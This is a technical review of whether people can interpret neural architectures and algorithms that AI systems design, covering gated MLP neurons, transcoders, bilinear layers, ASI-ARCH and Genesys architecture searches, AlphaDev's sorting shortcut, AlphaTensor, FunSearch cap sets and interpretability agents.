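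*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compares the input and output directions of neurons in 12 gated models. The two input directions were usually close to perpendicular, as in the example above, but could still represent the same concept. One neuron in OLMo-7B promotes "well" when both of its input directions indicate that "well" is coming, as after "Oh". Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. It makes the neuron more selective, because in two dimensions it responds positively to roughly a quarter of the plane rather than half.

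They also found a neuron that relies on Swish's small dip below zero. It usually suppresses "again", but when "again" is already a plausible next word, as after "once", the gate value becomes slightly negative and the neuron promotes the word instead. Earlier researchers had often treated activation functions like Swish as essentially ReLU, which would miss this behavior.

Some older findings did not carry over. In the gated models, neurons that remove a direction they detect were mostly in later layers, whereas in GPT-2, which has no gates, they were mostly in earlier ones. GPT-2 differs from the gated models in many other ways, so gating may not be the reason. Gerstner and Schütze chose their individual examples partly for being easy to interpret.

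### Neurons and transcoders

Methods for finding circuits also needed adjusting. A common method estimates a neuron's importance by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the output. When two numbers are multiplied together, this method credits the full product to each. In the first row of the table, each side would receive 1.76, for a total of 3.52. Arora and colleagues, who find circuits of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, halve the gradient at the multiplication, so each side receives 0.88. They also treat the sigmoid inside SiLU as a constant.

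Another option is to replace the MLP layer with something simpler. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Each transcoder feature has one input direction and one output direction, which removes the complications of gating. However, the transcoder only approximates the layer and may compute the output differently.

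Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many transcoder features are copies of gated neurons. They treated each neuron as two features, one for positive activations and one for negative. When the activation is large, $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)$ is close to $z$, so the neuron roughly computes a product. In the example above, that product is largest along the sum of the two input directions, $(1, 1)$, and most negative along their difference, $(1, -1)$. So each half of the neuron has a single effective input direction.

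In the late layers of Gemma models, features that matched a neuron in this way made up 58–83% of all feature activations. They were also the most reproducible. When the researchers trained two transcoders with a million features each on one layer, only about 22,000 features appeared in both, close to the 20,480 half-neurons in that layer. Keeping only the most active neurons, with a small learned correction, preserved the model's predictions better than a transcoder did but reproduced the layer's output less accurately.

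Transcoders still did better than neurons on narrow concepts. Their features responded to specific two-word phrases about 76% of the time, while neurons almost never did. The main results also cover only dense models with 1 to 27 billion weights, but most leading open models now use mixture-of-experts layers, as Shabalin and Piotrowski point out.

### Gates that can be read from the weights

Gating also suggested a way to make MLP layers easier to analyse. If a designer leaves out the SiLU, the layer becomes bilinear, the variant that scored 1.648 in Shazeer's test. Its effect along any chosen output direction $r$ is then

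$$r \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i (r \cdot w_{\text{out},i})(w_{\text{gate},i} \cdot h)(w_{\text{up},i} \cdot h) = \sum_k \lambda_k (v_k \cdot h)^2.$$

The first sum runs over the neurons. The second comes from collecting their weights into one symmetric matrix and finding its eigenvectors $v_k$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_k$. For the single neuron above, with $r$ along its output direction, the eigenvectors point along $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, with eigenvalues $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. A researcher can therefore find the input directions that raise or lower an output without running the model on any text, a kind of analysis that ordinary MLP layers had prevented.

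Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, applied the method to toy tasks, image classifiers and language models, and found that a few interpretable eigenvectors often accounted for most of the computation. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) extends the approach to transformers that also use bilinear attention, and reports that these models perform comparably to standard transformers on language tasks.

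Deployed models still don't use these layers. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) notes that they perform worse than SwiGLU in some settings and proposes a compromise function. A developer would also have to train a bilinear model from scratch, because the equation above doesn't hold when the SiLU is present. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) avoids retraining by fitting a separate bilinear network to an ordinary model's activations, but the researcher then studies a model of the activations instead of the layer itself.

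### How far the precedent goes

These cases are good evidence that machine-found components aren't necessarily hard to interpret. Swish is a one-line formula, and the Puzzle search mostly simplified a model that people had designed. People also designed the gate, which forced researchers to change how they read neurons, so whether a person or a machine designed a component is a poor guide to how hard it will be to interpret.

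But people filtered every machine-found component that reached these models. David So and colleagues removed the unnecessary parts of Primer and recommended only changes that other developers could easily adopt. A company that used a language model to propose a whole architecture might ship the winning design without removing its unnecessary parts, especially if nobody could tell which parts those were.

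The searches also left most of the transformer unchanged. Swish and squared ReLU changed one function inside the MLP layer, and Puzzle's replacements had to fit the existing residual stream. Even so, Gerstner and Schütze's study of gated neurons came five years after Shazeer introduced SwiGLU. None of these cases shows what would happen if a search replaced the residual stream or the basic division of labour between layers.

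## What do architectures designed by AI look like?

The searches that produced Swish and NVIDIA's layer layouts could only combine options that people had listed in advance. A language model can write the code for a new layer using anything it has learned about neural networks, so the range of possible designs is practically unlimited. It can also explain in plain English why each change should work, which gives interpretability researchers a written reason that the older searches did not provide.

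Liu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, used language models in this way to run 1,773 experiments. Their system, ASI-ARCH, starts from DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that people designed. Each DeltaNet head carries the past in a matrix $S_t$ and updates it at every token:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t.$$

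As in ordinary attention, $q_t$, $k_t$ and $v_t$ are the token's query, key and value. The head looks up $k_t$ in its state, compares the result with $v_t$, and corrects the state by a fraction $\beta_t$ of the difference. It then reads the state with $q_t$. Gated DeltaNet, the version in Qwen3.5, also lets the old state fade.

### How ASI-ARCH works

ASI-ARCH repeats the same steps for every new design:

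1. **Choose a parent.** The system keeps the 50 highest-scoring designs so far. It picks one of the top ten at random to modify and four from the other 40 as examples.
2. **Write a new layer.** A language model reads summaries of these designs and their results, rewrites the parent's code and explains the change.
3. **Check it.** The system finds the five most similar explanations from earlier experiments, and a language model decides whether the idea is new. Another check looks for errors, such as a layer that can see future tokens.
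4. **Train it.** The system trains a model with 20 million weights on a billion tokens. If the code crashes, a language model reads the error log and repairs it.
5. **Score it.** The score combines the training loss, the benchmark results and a language model's opinion of the design.
6. **Explain the result.** A language model compares the design with its parent and with other modifications of the same parent, then writes down what it thinks helped or hurt. The system uses this analysis to look up relevant ideas from nearly 100 papers on linear attention, and passes both on to later rounds.

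The score is

$$\text{fitness} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}}) + \sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}}) + J\big].$$

The two $\Delta$ terms measure improvement over DeltaNet. The sigmoid $\sigma$ makes small improvements count and keeps very large ones from dominating. $J$ is a language model's rating of the design's novelty, complexity and efficiency as well as its performance, so an idea that merely sounds good can raise the design's score.

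Liu and colleagues leave the model less freedom than the word "discovery" suggests. They instruct it to preserve the layer's inputs and outputs, the width of the network and the number of heads. They also forbid operations whose compute grows with the square of the text's length, which rules out standard attention. The system discards any resulting model whose loss is more than 10% below the baseline's, on the assumption that it has seen future tokens, so it would also discard a real improvement of that size.

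### How good the designs are

About three quarters of the small models beat DeltaNet on both loss and benchmarks, so DeltaNet was not a hard baseline at that size. Liu and colleagues retrained about 400 of the designs with 340 million weights and kept 105. All 105 also beat Gated DeltaNet, by 0.27 to 2.48 points on the average of seven tests.

The small models' scores only roughly predicted those of the larger ones. HyenaMAFR had the highest test average at 20 million weights but a middling one at 340 million. The best design at 340 million had been unremarkable at 20 million. Liu and colleagues used only 500 questions from each test in the small-scale search. With scores near 40%, chance would typically move a seven-test average by about 0.8 points, as large as many of the differences between designs.

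They then trained five designs with 1.3 billion weights on 15 billion tokens. An earlier version of the paper tested the same five at 340 million weights, on the same number of tokens. The table compares two of them with Mamba-2:

| Model | Lead over DeltaNet at 340 million weights | Lead at 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 (designed by people) | 1.30 | 0.34 |
| PathGateFusionNet | 1.97 | 0.44 |
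| FusionGatedFIRNet | 1.75 | 0.97 |

The best AI design gained just under one point over DeltaNet, and the leads were smaller in the larger models. More than half of PathGateFusionNet's lead at 340 million weights came from one yes-or-no reading test, BoolQ, on which DeltaNet did unusually badly. The search also used most of the tests in the final comparison to select designs, which somewhat favours the AI designs.

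These improvements are useful if they hold up, but they are small for a paper that compares its results to AlphaGo's Move 37. Fifteen billion tokens is also very little training by current standards. Park and colleagues used a trillion to train a model of about the same size without outliers.

### Mostly familiar ideas

Liu and colleagues used a language model to classify where the ideas in the designs came from. It attributed 51.7% to the research literature and 38.2% to the system's own earlier experiments, and classified 10.1% as original. These classifications are guesses based on the finished designs, and an idea that looks original may have appeared in a paper the model wasn't given. Still, the designs also suggest that few of the ideas were new. They converge on gates and convolutions, which people were already using in linear-attention models. More than half of the distinct names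 of the 105 designs contain the word "gate", and another 15 contain "router".

The system reached this result even though it prompted the model to consider thermodynamics, quantum theory, topology and developmental biology when a proposal was too similar to earlier ones.

In a later test, Liu and colleagues replaced their hand-picked library of papers with one that GPT-5.5 had assembled. The best design after 120 experiments scored 2.55 out of 3, compared with 2.52 and 2.43 in two runs with the original library.

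### Genesys

*Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) describes Genesys, a system that produced 1,162 designs and fully tested 1,062 of them. It started with models of 14 million weights and tested only the more promising designs at larger sizes, up to 350 million. The best designs beat comparable models such as GPT-2 and Mamba-2 on six of nine common benchmarks.

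In Genesys, one language model writes a research proposal, drawing on a library of 297 papers, and another reviews it critically. Other models plan and write the code only after the reviewer accepts the proposal. They write it one unit at a time, and each unit has to pass automatic checks and get at least three out of five from a model that compares it with the proposal.

Genesys represents every design as a tree of these units. A standard transformer block divides into units that include multi-head attention. To make a new design, the system can replace one unit or combine units from two parents. In one case, it replaced the feedforward unit of an RWKV block with a new unit called SpectralAdaptiveRWKV6Attention. A researcher can see which unit changed and compare the two versions. Circuit analysis could also naturally start with the units in this tree.

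### Agents in 2026

In more recent studies, the instructions and the procedure strongly shaped what AI systems designed. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one agent worked on an image network for about ten weeks. The network had to use attention between channels instead of between positions in the image, an unusual constraint that made standard recipes less useful. The agent ran about 100 experiments, changed one thing in each, and kept a change only if the result improved.

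One early idea accounted for roughly 80% of the total gain on the image benchmark CIFAR-10. The agent mostly proposed small, cautious changes. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute this largely to their rule of keeping only changes that immediately improved results. They later asked for bolder ideas and gave five examples, and the agent's remaining experiments included versions of all five.

*An Agentic AI Scientific Community for Automated Neural Operator Discovery* (Loo and Braga-Neto, 2026) tested whether language models were responsible for the quality of the designs. It simulated a community of 16 laboratories designing neural operators, networks that approximate the solutions of differential equations. The language models chose from five fixed types of block, so this was closer to the older kind of search. They chose to mix different types in 99.8% of their decisions.

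When simple rules made the choices instead, the networks were just as accurate on all five problems, within the variation between runs. But the rules often produced nearly uniform designs, such as a stack of Fourier blocks. The language models' hybrids used more weights than the rule-based designs on three of the five problems. Loo and Braga-Neto describe the hybrids as economical, and on one fluid-flow problem the hybrids used 2.2 million weights on average, compared with 5.6 million for the rule-based designs. The language models favored mixtures partly because the prompt told them to preserve diversity.

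A mixture gives interpretability researchers more kinds of parts to explain. If language models tend to mix components whether or not the task requires it, their designs may be more complicated than necessary. The evidence comes from one fairly small language model working on equations, so it only hints at how stronger systems would design chatbots.

*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) combines the two kinds of search. A language model designs a network, then divides it into up to 20 slots with up to eight alternatives for each. A conventional search program then tries combinations. The method gave the best result on 11 of 17 tasks, none of which was text generation. On one image task, the search program cut the error from 45.08% to 38.71% by replacing modules in the later stages and adding small operations in the earlier ones. The language model can generate an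 explanation for each alternative it proposes, but the search program selects the final combination without producing one.

### Can people understand these designs?

The code is the easiest part to understand. ASI-ARCH's designs are ordinary PyTorch programs, and each one can replace a standard layer. A researcher can trace every operation and work out its formula. This may take a while because each design modifies a parent that modified its own parent, and parts can remain long after they stop being useful. Liu and colleagues tell the model to consider removing outdated features, and they dropped overly complex designs before the larger tests. But ASI-ARCH's loop has no step that removes one part at a time to see whether it matters. When So and colleagues did this by hand for Primer, they found that much of the evolved code was useless.

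The AI's stated reason for a design is also easy to read, but less trustworthy. Liu and colleagues ask the model for "breakthrough" architectures and tell it to write the code first and explain it afterwards, which encourages a confident explanation of whatever the code happens to do. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent had to record its reason before each experiment and the result afterwards, so a reader can at least check whether its predictions were correct. Neither procedure guarantees that a design works for the reason given.

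The true reason a design works is the hardest thing to establish. ASI-ARCH compares related designs in its analysis step. Liu and colleagues intend this to resemble an ablation study, in which researchers remove a part and measure what is lost. But related designs can differ in several ways at once, and a language model then has to guess which difference mattered. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent changed one thing at a time, which gives much clearer evidence. Even then, a change that helps one version of a network may not help another version or a larger one.

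PathGateFusionNet might work for a different reason than the one given for its design. Its stated purpose is to resolve a trade-off between local and global reasoning, using a router that sets how much each token draws on nearby and distant text. But the design also adds convolutions, which might be enough to improve the scores on their own. A researcher could test this by training the same network with the router's settings fixed at their average values. If it did just as well, the stated explanation would be wrong even though the design works. Training a second version with the router but without the extra convolutions would test whether the router alone is enough. The network has 340 million weights, so a laboratory could run both experiments cheaply.

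### PathGateFusionNet part by part

These projects measured how well their designs performed, so their results don't show how well interpretability tools would work on those designs. The following analysis of one design is based on reasoning, not an experiment.

PathGateFusionNet has these parts:

- a path that copies the current token's value directly;
- a short-range path and a long-range path, taken here to be convolutions, as in closely related ASI-ARCH designs;
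- DeltaNet's own state update;
- a two-stage router, which first divides a budget between the copy and everything else, then divides the rest among the other three paths;
- a small connection that always stays on, so that the router can't switch everything off;
- an output gate for each head.

In simplified form, one head's output at token $t$ is

$$y_t = g_t\Big[c_t v_t + (1-c_t)\big(a_t\,\mathrm{short}_t + b_t\,\mathrm{long}_t + d_t\,o_t\big)\Big] + r_t.$$

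Here $c_t$ is the share for copying, $a_t + b_t + d_t = 1$, $o_t$ is the output of DeltaNet's state, $g_t$ is the output gate and $r_t$ is the connection that stays on. If the router gives 25% to copying and divides the remaining 75% in the proportions 40%, 20% and 40%, the state supplies only 30% of the mixture and the convolutions supply 45%.

The layer replaces attention and nothing else. As in the standard DeltaNet model, the surrounding code adds its output to the residual stream and then runs an ordinary MLP layer. This leads to the following predictions:

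| Tool | Prediction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes, steering vectors and SAEs on the residual stream | Work unchanged | The stream has the same form as before |
| Logit lens | Works unchanged | Each layer still adds to the stream |
| Patching whole layers, causal abstraction | Work unchanged | Researchers can read and overwrite the activations |
| Circuits made of MLP neurons | Work unchanged | The new layer leaves the MLP alone |
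| Patching inside the new layer | Needs adapting | A patch can change the router's choices |
| Attention patterns and knockout | Need adapting | Researchers have to calculate the pattern and cover several paths |
| Circuit analysis with heads as units | Needs adapting | Each head now contains four paths and a router |
| Analysis of weights alone | Needs a new derivation | The router and state update have different formulas |
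| Changing attention scores before the softmax | Has nothing to attach to | The layer computes no such scores |
| Replacing the stored key or value of one earlier token | Has nothing to attach to | The state blends the earlier tokens together |

"Work unchanged" refers to the method, not to old findings or to probes and SAEs trained on other models.

#### Calculating an attention pattern

Recovering an attention pattern should be easier here than it was for Mamba. With the keys, queries and $\beta$ held fixed, DeltaNet's update is linear in the values, so it unrolls into a weighted sum:

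$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{t,j}\,v_j, \qquad \alpha_{t,j} = \beta_j\, k_j^\top M_{j+1} \cdots M_t\, q_t, \qquad M_i = I - \beta_i k_i k_i^\top.$$

When $j = t$, the product contains no $M$ matrices. Each $M_i$ removes part of what the state had stored under keys similar to $k_i$. The formula gives one number for each pair of tokens in each head, whereas Mamba has a separate pattern for every channel.

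The convolutions are even simpler. If they are linear, the weight they give to a token depends only on how far back it is, so a researcher can read the pattern from the trained weights. The router then determines how to combine these patterns at each token. But in standard DeltaNet, a short convolution followed by a SiLU mixes neighbouring tokens before the values reach any of these paths. The same kind of mixing caused problems for attention knockout in Mamba. Because the SiLU is nonlinear, researchers also can't trace the values back to individual tokens by multiplying matrices.

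#### Blocking one path at a time

Knockout has a further problem here, because the paths can substitute for one another. If a researcher stops the state from using a token three positions back, the answer may not change, because both convolutions can still carry information from that token. To test nearby tokens, the researcher has to block all the paths together. A token beyond the reach of the longer convolution is a cleaner test, though earlier layers may already have moved its information closer.

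A patch can also change the routing in later layers, as in mixture-of-experts models, so researchers should repeat the patch with that routing held fixed. If the router uses statistics of the paths' outputs, as in some related designs, a patch can change the routing even within the same layer.

FusionGatedFIRNet would be easier to study in this respect. It gates each path independently, so raising one path's weight doesn't automatically lower the others'.

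The router also gives researchers new data to plot, namely the shares it assigns to copying, nearby text, distant text and the state for each head and token. Researchers would need to read these plots as cautiously as attention patterns, because a path with a small share may carry the one fact that determines the answer.

#### Designs with a looser interface

Most of these predictions should hold for the other ASI-ARCH designs, because those designs have to fit into the same place and they mostly use similar parts. The predictions depend on rules that Liu and colleagues imposed so that new layers would run in existing code.

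Cheng and colleagues set looser rules for Genesys. A block has to accept and return vectors of the same length, use no information from future tokens, and train properly. These rules guarantee that researchers have places to attach probes and patches, but they don't require a block to add its output to its input. A valid Genesys design could overwrite the vector in every block, leaving no additive stream for the logit lens to read.

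## Can people explain algorithms that AI systems discover?

Nobody has yet established why the best ASI-ARCH designs work. But AI systems have also been discovering ordinary algorithms since at least 2022, and people have had longer to study those. Understanding an algorithm can mean checking that it gives the right results, following its steps, or knowing why it works well enough to simplify it or extend it to new cases. The best-known examples come from four systems built by Google DeepMind:

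| System | What it found | Form of the result | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor (2022) | Ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications | Lists of coefficients | Multiply out the coefficients |
| AlphaDev (2023) | Routines for sorting a few numbers | Assembly instructions | Run them on every possible ordering |
| FunSearch (2023) | Large sets of vectors that avoid a pattern, and rules for packing bins | Short programs | Run the program and test what it produces |
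| AlphaEvolve (2025) | A way to multiply 4×4 complex matrices, among other results | Code, and coefficients that the code produced | Multiply out the coefficients |

### The instruction AlphaDev left out

AlphaDev's routine for sorting three numbers is short enough to explain completely. It has 17 instructions, one fewer than the best routine written by people. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes how AlphaDev writes programs in assembly language, the basic instructions that a processor carries out. AlphaDev starts with an empty program and adds one instruction at a time. The system runs each program on test inputs and rewards AlphaDev for correct outputs and for short or fast code.

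Justine (2023), in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, prints the full routine and marks the line that AlphaDev did without. Call the three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$. The program spends three instructions loading them into registers, the processor's working storage, and three storing the results. In between, it makes three comparisons:

1. Compare $b$ with $c$. Call the smaller one $B$ and the larger one $C$.
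2. Compare $a$ with $C$. The larger is the largest of all three numbers. Call the smaller one $m$.
3. Compare $m$ with $B$. The smaller comes first in the output and the larger comes second.

In the older routine, each comparison takes four instructions: a copy, the comparison itself and two conditional moves. AlphaDev's version has no copy in step 3. At that point the register for the first output, $X$, still contains $a$. The older routine copies $m$ into $X$ and then replaces it with $B$ if $m \ge B$. Without the copy, there are two cases:

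- If $m \ge B$, the program writes $B$ into $X$ anyway, so it doesn't matter what $X$ contained.
- If $m < B$, then $X$ should contain $m$. Since $B \le C$, $m$ must also be less than $C$. But $m$ is the smaller of $a$ and $C$, so $m$ is $a$, which $X$ already contains.

| Input | $B$, $C$ | $m$ | $X$ before step 3 | What happens to $X$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 2 | 3 | Becomes 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
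| 1, 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | Stays 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3, 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 | 3 | Becomes 2 | 2, 2, 3 |

The last row shows that the shortcut makes ties important. If the program replaced $X$ only when $m$ was strictly greater than $B$, it would output 3, 2, 3. The older routine would still work with that change, because it would already have copied a 2 into $X$.

Checking the routine is even easier than explaining it. It only compares and moves numbers, so its behaviour depends only on their order. Three numbers can be ordered in 13 ways, including ties, so such a routine is correct if it sorts one example of each ordering correctly.

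Mankowitz and colleagues explain the shortcut more briefly. The older code computes $\min(A, B, C)$ as its first output, but $\min(A, B)$ is enough if an earlier step ensures that $B \le C$. They explain a second shortcut, in a routine for eight numbers, the same way. Earlier steps ensure that $D \ge \min(A, C)$, so the program can compute $\min(A, C)$ instead of $\min(A, C, D)$.

In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, Mankowitz and Michi (2023) write that the first shortcut "looks like a mistake". It confused Justine too, who translated the published fragment into runnable code, gave it 3, 1, 2 and got back 2, 1, 3. The fragment turned out to be only part of a sort, and it relies on two of the numbers already being in order. (Justine's translation needs the second number to be larger than the third.)

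The version people now use is much clearer. DeepMind's researchers rewrote the routines in C++ for a standard programming library. They made the shortcut a separate function and noted in a comment that two of its three inputs must already be in order. Justine's C translation uses this function once to sort three numbers and three times to sort five. People therefore understand the shortcut in all three senses, including how to use it elsewhere.

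Understanding the routine didn't settle whether it was the best possible. Mankowitz and colleagues reported that a brute-force search had proved no program shorter than 17 instructions could sort three numbers. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) gives two counterexamples. One has 14 instructions and uses a loop. The other has 15, with no loops or branches, and looks up each number's place in a small table. AlphaDev could use only some of the processor's instructions, and could read each memory location only once and write to it only once, so the brute-force search probably didn't cover these programs. Neri also wrote a plain C++ version that compiles to 18 instructions. AlphaDev's routine is one instruction shorter but took 6–29% longer in Neri's benchmarks.

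Ordinary search can now find these sorting routines too. Ullrich and Hack's *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* describes a method that runs on a notebook computer and finds them about a hundred times faster than AlphaDev. It can also list every correct routine for at least one input length. With a complete list, researchers can see which features all the solutions share and which are particular to the one an AI system found.

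### Matrix multiplication as lists of numbers

AlphaTensor's results are just as easy to check but much harder to explain. The usual way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, though it needs more additions. One of his seven products is $(a_1 + a_4)(b_1 + b_4)$, where $a_1$ to $a_4$ and $b_1$ to $b_4$ are the entries of the two matrices.

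Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, write every such scheme as a list of vectors. Product number $r$ has a vector $u^{(r)}$ that says how to combine the entries of the first matrix, a vector $v^{(r)}$ for the second, and a vector $w^{(r)}$ that says where the product goes:

$$m_r = (u^{(r)} \cdot a)(v^{(r)} \cdot b), \qquad c_i = \sum_r w_i^{(r)} m_r.$$

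For Strassen's product above, $u$, $v$ and $w$ are all $(1, 0, 0, 1)$. The scheme is correct for all matrices if

$$\sum_r u_i^{(r)} v_j^{(r)} w_k^{(r)} = T_{ijk}$$

for every $i$, $j$ and $k$, where $T$ is a fixed table of zeros and ones that defines matrix multiplication. Fawzi and colleagues allowed only a few whole numbers as coefficients, such as −2 to 2, so rounding can't affect the check.

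AlphaTensor found a scheme for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, compared with 49 when Strassen's method is applied twice. The new scheme works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where $1 + 1 = 0$. It has $47 \times 3 \times 16 = 2{,}256$ coefficients, and a computer can quickly prove it correct by checking $16^3 = 4{,}096$ equations. A person can also follow the steps, because each one is a sum or a product. But checking the equations only shows that the unwanted terms cancel, not why 47 products are enough.

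For multiplying 4×4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor found more than 14,000 schemes that use 49 multiplications. The only one known before was Strassen's method applied twice, which is easy to explain. It treats each 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 matrix of blocks and multiplies the blocks by the same method. None of the new schemes has that structure. With so many alternatives, most of them may have no particular reason behind them except that they satisfy the equations.

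People found a general rule in an easier problem. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) recounts how AlphaTensor's solutions for small skew-symmetric matrices, in which $a_{ji} = -a_{ij}$, led to a proven algorithm for every size. Multiplying an $n \times n$ matrix of this kind by a vector had taken about $n^2$ multiplications, and the new algorithm needs only about half as many. One way to reach that count is to rewrite each output as

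$$c_i = \sum_j a_{ij} b_j = \sum_{j \neq i} a_{ij}(b_j - b_i) + b_i \sum_j a_{ij}.$$

Swapping $i$ and $j$ reverses the sign of both $a_{ij}$ and $b_j - b_i$. Their product stays the same, so one multiplication can be used for both $c_i$ and $c_j$. There are $n(n-1)/2$ such pairs, and the last term adds $n$ more multiplications, for a total of $n(n+1)/2$. When $n = 100$, the method uses 5,050 multiplications instead of about 10,000. Anyone who understands the sign argument can use the method at any size without another search.

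People can also improve a scheme without finding such an argument. AlphaTensor reduced the number of multiplications for 5×5 matrices modulo 2 from 98 to 96. Soon after, in 2022, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer got it down to 95 by transforming AlphaTensor's scheme until they could eliminate one of its products. They needed to know which changes would keep the scheme correct, but not why the original worked.

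AlphaEvolve uses language models to rewrite programs. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov, Vũ and colleagues reported a way to multiply 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic then transformed it into a version whose coefficients are ordinary fractions, so it no longer needs complex numbers. The code AlphaEvolve produced was readable, but it was a procedure that searched for coefficients by gradient descent. People can learn from it how the search worked, but it doesn't explain why the scheme needs only 48 multiplications.

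### Reading a program for cap sets

People learned most from FunSearch, whose results were programs from the start. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) applied it to the cap set problem in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. A cap set is a collection of lists of $n$ numbers, each number being 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lists add up to zero modulo 3. Mathematicians want the largest cap set possible, but they know its exact size only up to $n = 6$.

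Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote most of the program themselves. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority vector that keeps the set a valid cap set. A language model wrote only the function that assigns the priorities, and FunSearch kept the versions that led to larger sets. The result is always a valid cap set, whatever the priority function, so people can trust it without understanding the function.

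For $n = 8$, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors, while the previous best had 496. The researchers noticed that the code checks whether a vector has the same entry at matching distances from its two ends. This led them to think in terms of reflections, and they simplified the code by hand into an explicit construction of the set. It resembles the Hill cap, a known optimal set for $n = 6$.

Reading the code was even more useful in a related problem. Mathematicians combine small cap sets into large ones using collections of vectors called admissible sets. Better admissible sets give a higher lower bound on the cap set capacity, the rate at which the largest cap sets grow with $n$. FunSearch's first result raised the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then noticed that its code treated the vectors' 12 coordinates as four groups of three. They checked the admissible set and found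 that rotating the coordinates within any group left the set unchanged.

The researchers restricted the next search to sets with this kind of symmetry. There are far fewer such sets, so FunSearch could handle much larger cases, and the lower bound rose to 2.2202. That is still far from the best upper bound, 2.756. More of the increase came from reading the code than from the original discovery.

FunSearch also found rules for packing items of different sizes into as few bins as possible, when each item has to go into a bin as soon as it arrives. A common rule puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room. Several of FunSearch's programs do this only when the item fits very tightly, and otherwise usually choose a bin with more space. This avoids small gaps that later items are unlikely to fill. On simulated data with 100,000 items, FunSearch's rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical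 minimum, compared with 3.79% for the common rule. People can explain the strategy in plain English, but the evidence that it works well comes from benchmarks rather than a proof.

### Why people could understand these results

Algorithms with short descriptions were much easier to explain. A person can go through 17 instructions one at a time, and a few lines of code generate an admissible set with more than 200,000 vectors. AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication scheme has 2,256 coefficients and no equally short description.

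FunSearch was also designed to favour short programs. When programs had the same scores, it was more likely to choose the shorter ones as examples for the language model to improve. Symmetric sets tend to need less code, so this preference may have helped produce the symmetry that people later noticed. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also say the programs look more like human code because the language model was trained on code written by people. However, they judge the programs easier to read than a list of numbers, which is a low standard.

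Most of the problems, such as sorting three numbers or multiplying two matrices, also had an exact specification, so people could simplify a result, discard the parts that made no difference, and check at once that it was still correct. In bin packing, by contrast, a simplified rule might do slightly worse on some inputs, and a researcher would have to measure by how much.

### How far this applies to architectures

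An AI-designed architecture is also a program that people can read. A search for architectures could favor shorter code among designs with equal scores, as FunSearch does. That would probably leave researchers with fewer useless parts to remove.

The comparison fails after training, because a sorting algorithm's code fully determines how it sorts, but a trained network's behavior also depends on weights that the architecture's code doesn't specify. AlphaEvolve's matrix result is a closer parallel, because a readable program produced numbers that people still had to explain separately. But PathGateFusionNet has 340 million weights, about 150,000 times the number of coefficients in AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication scheme.

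A trained language model also has no exact specification. Developers can measure how well it predicts text or answers benchmark questions, as Romera-Paredes and colleagues measured their packing rules, but no finite set of tests can prove that it will always respond correctly. People often don't agree on what the correct response is. Researchers therefore can't simplify a mechanism inside the model and prove that they have preserved everything important, as they could with the sorting routine.

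Some tasks that networks learn, such as modular addition and continuing repeated text, have an exact or nearly exact specification. Researchers have explained in unusual detail how networks do both. They could start with similar tasks when they study a new architecture, because they would at least know what the network was supposed to compute.

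## Could AI systems supply the missing understanding?

AI systems can propose architectures much faster than people can study them. They might also help people keep up, either by doing interpretability research or by designing networks that are easier to understand.

### Agents that study networks

In the first attempts at automated interpretability, people chose the experiments and a language model described the results. In 2023, for example, researchers had GPT-4 write explanations of individual neurons in GPT-2. *AI agents help explain other AI systems* (Gordon, 2024) describes a system from MIT in which the language model also chose the experiments. The model could feed any input to an unknown function and see the output. Given an artificial neuron, it might try "tree", "happiness" and "car", find that "car" activates the neuron most, and then try planes and boats.

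The MIT researchers knew what each function did, so they could mark the agent's answers. The agent did better than earlier methods but failed to describe almost half of the functions accurately. It often missed irregular behaviour because it tested too few inputs in the relevant range.

Newer agents study a network's internals. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built HyVE, an agent that takes a circuit someone has already located and explains its parts one at a time. They tested it on models including a small transformer that reports what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". HyVE observed that the first MLP layer's output had a different size on "x" than on other tokens, and guessed that the layer detects "x". It then planned to swap the layer's activations between the two kinds of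 token, predicting that the model would count them as if they had traded places. If such a test refutes a guess, HyVE makes another, up to three per part.

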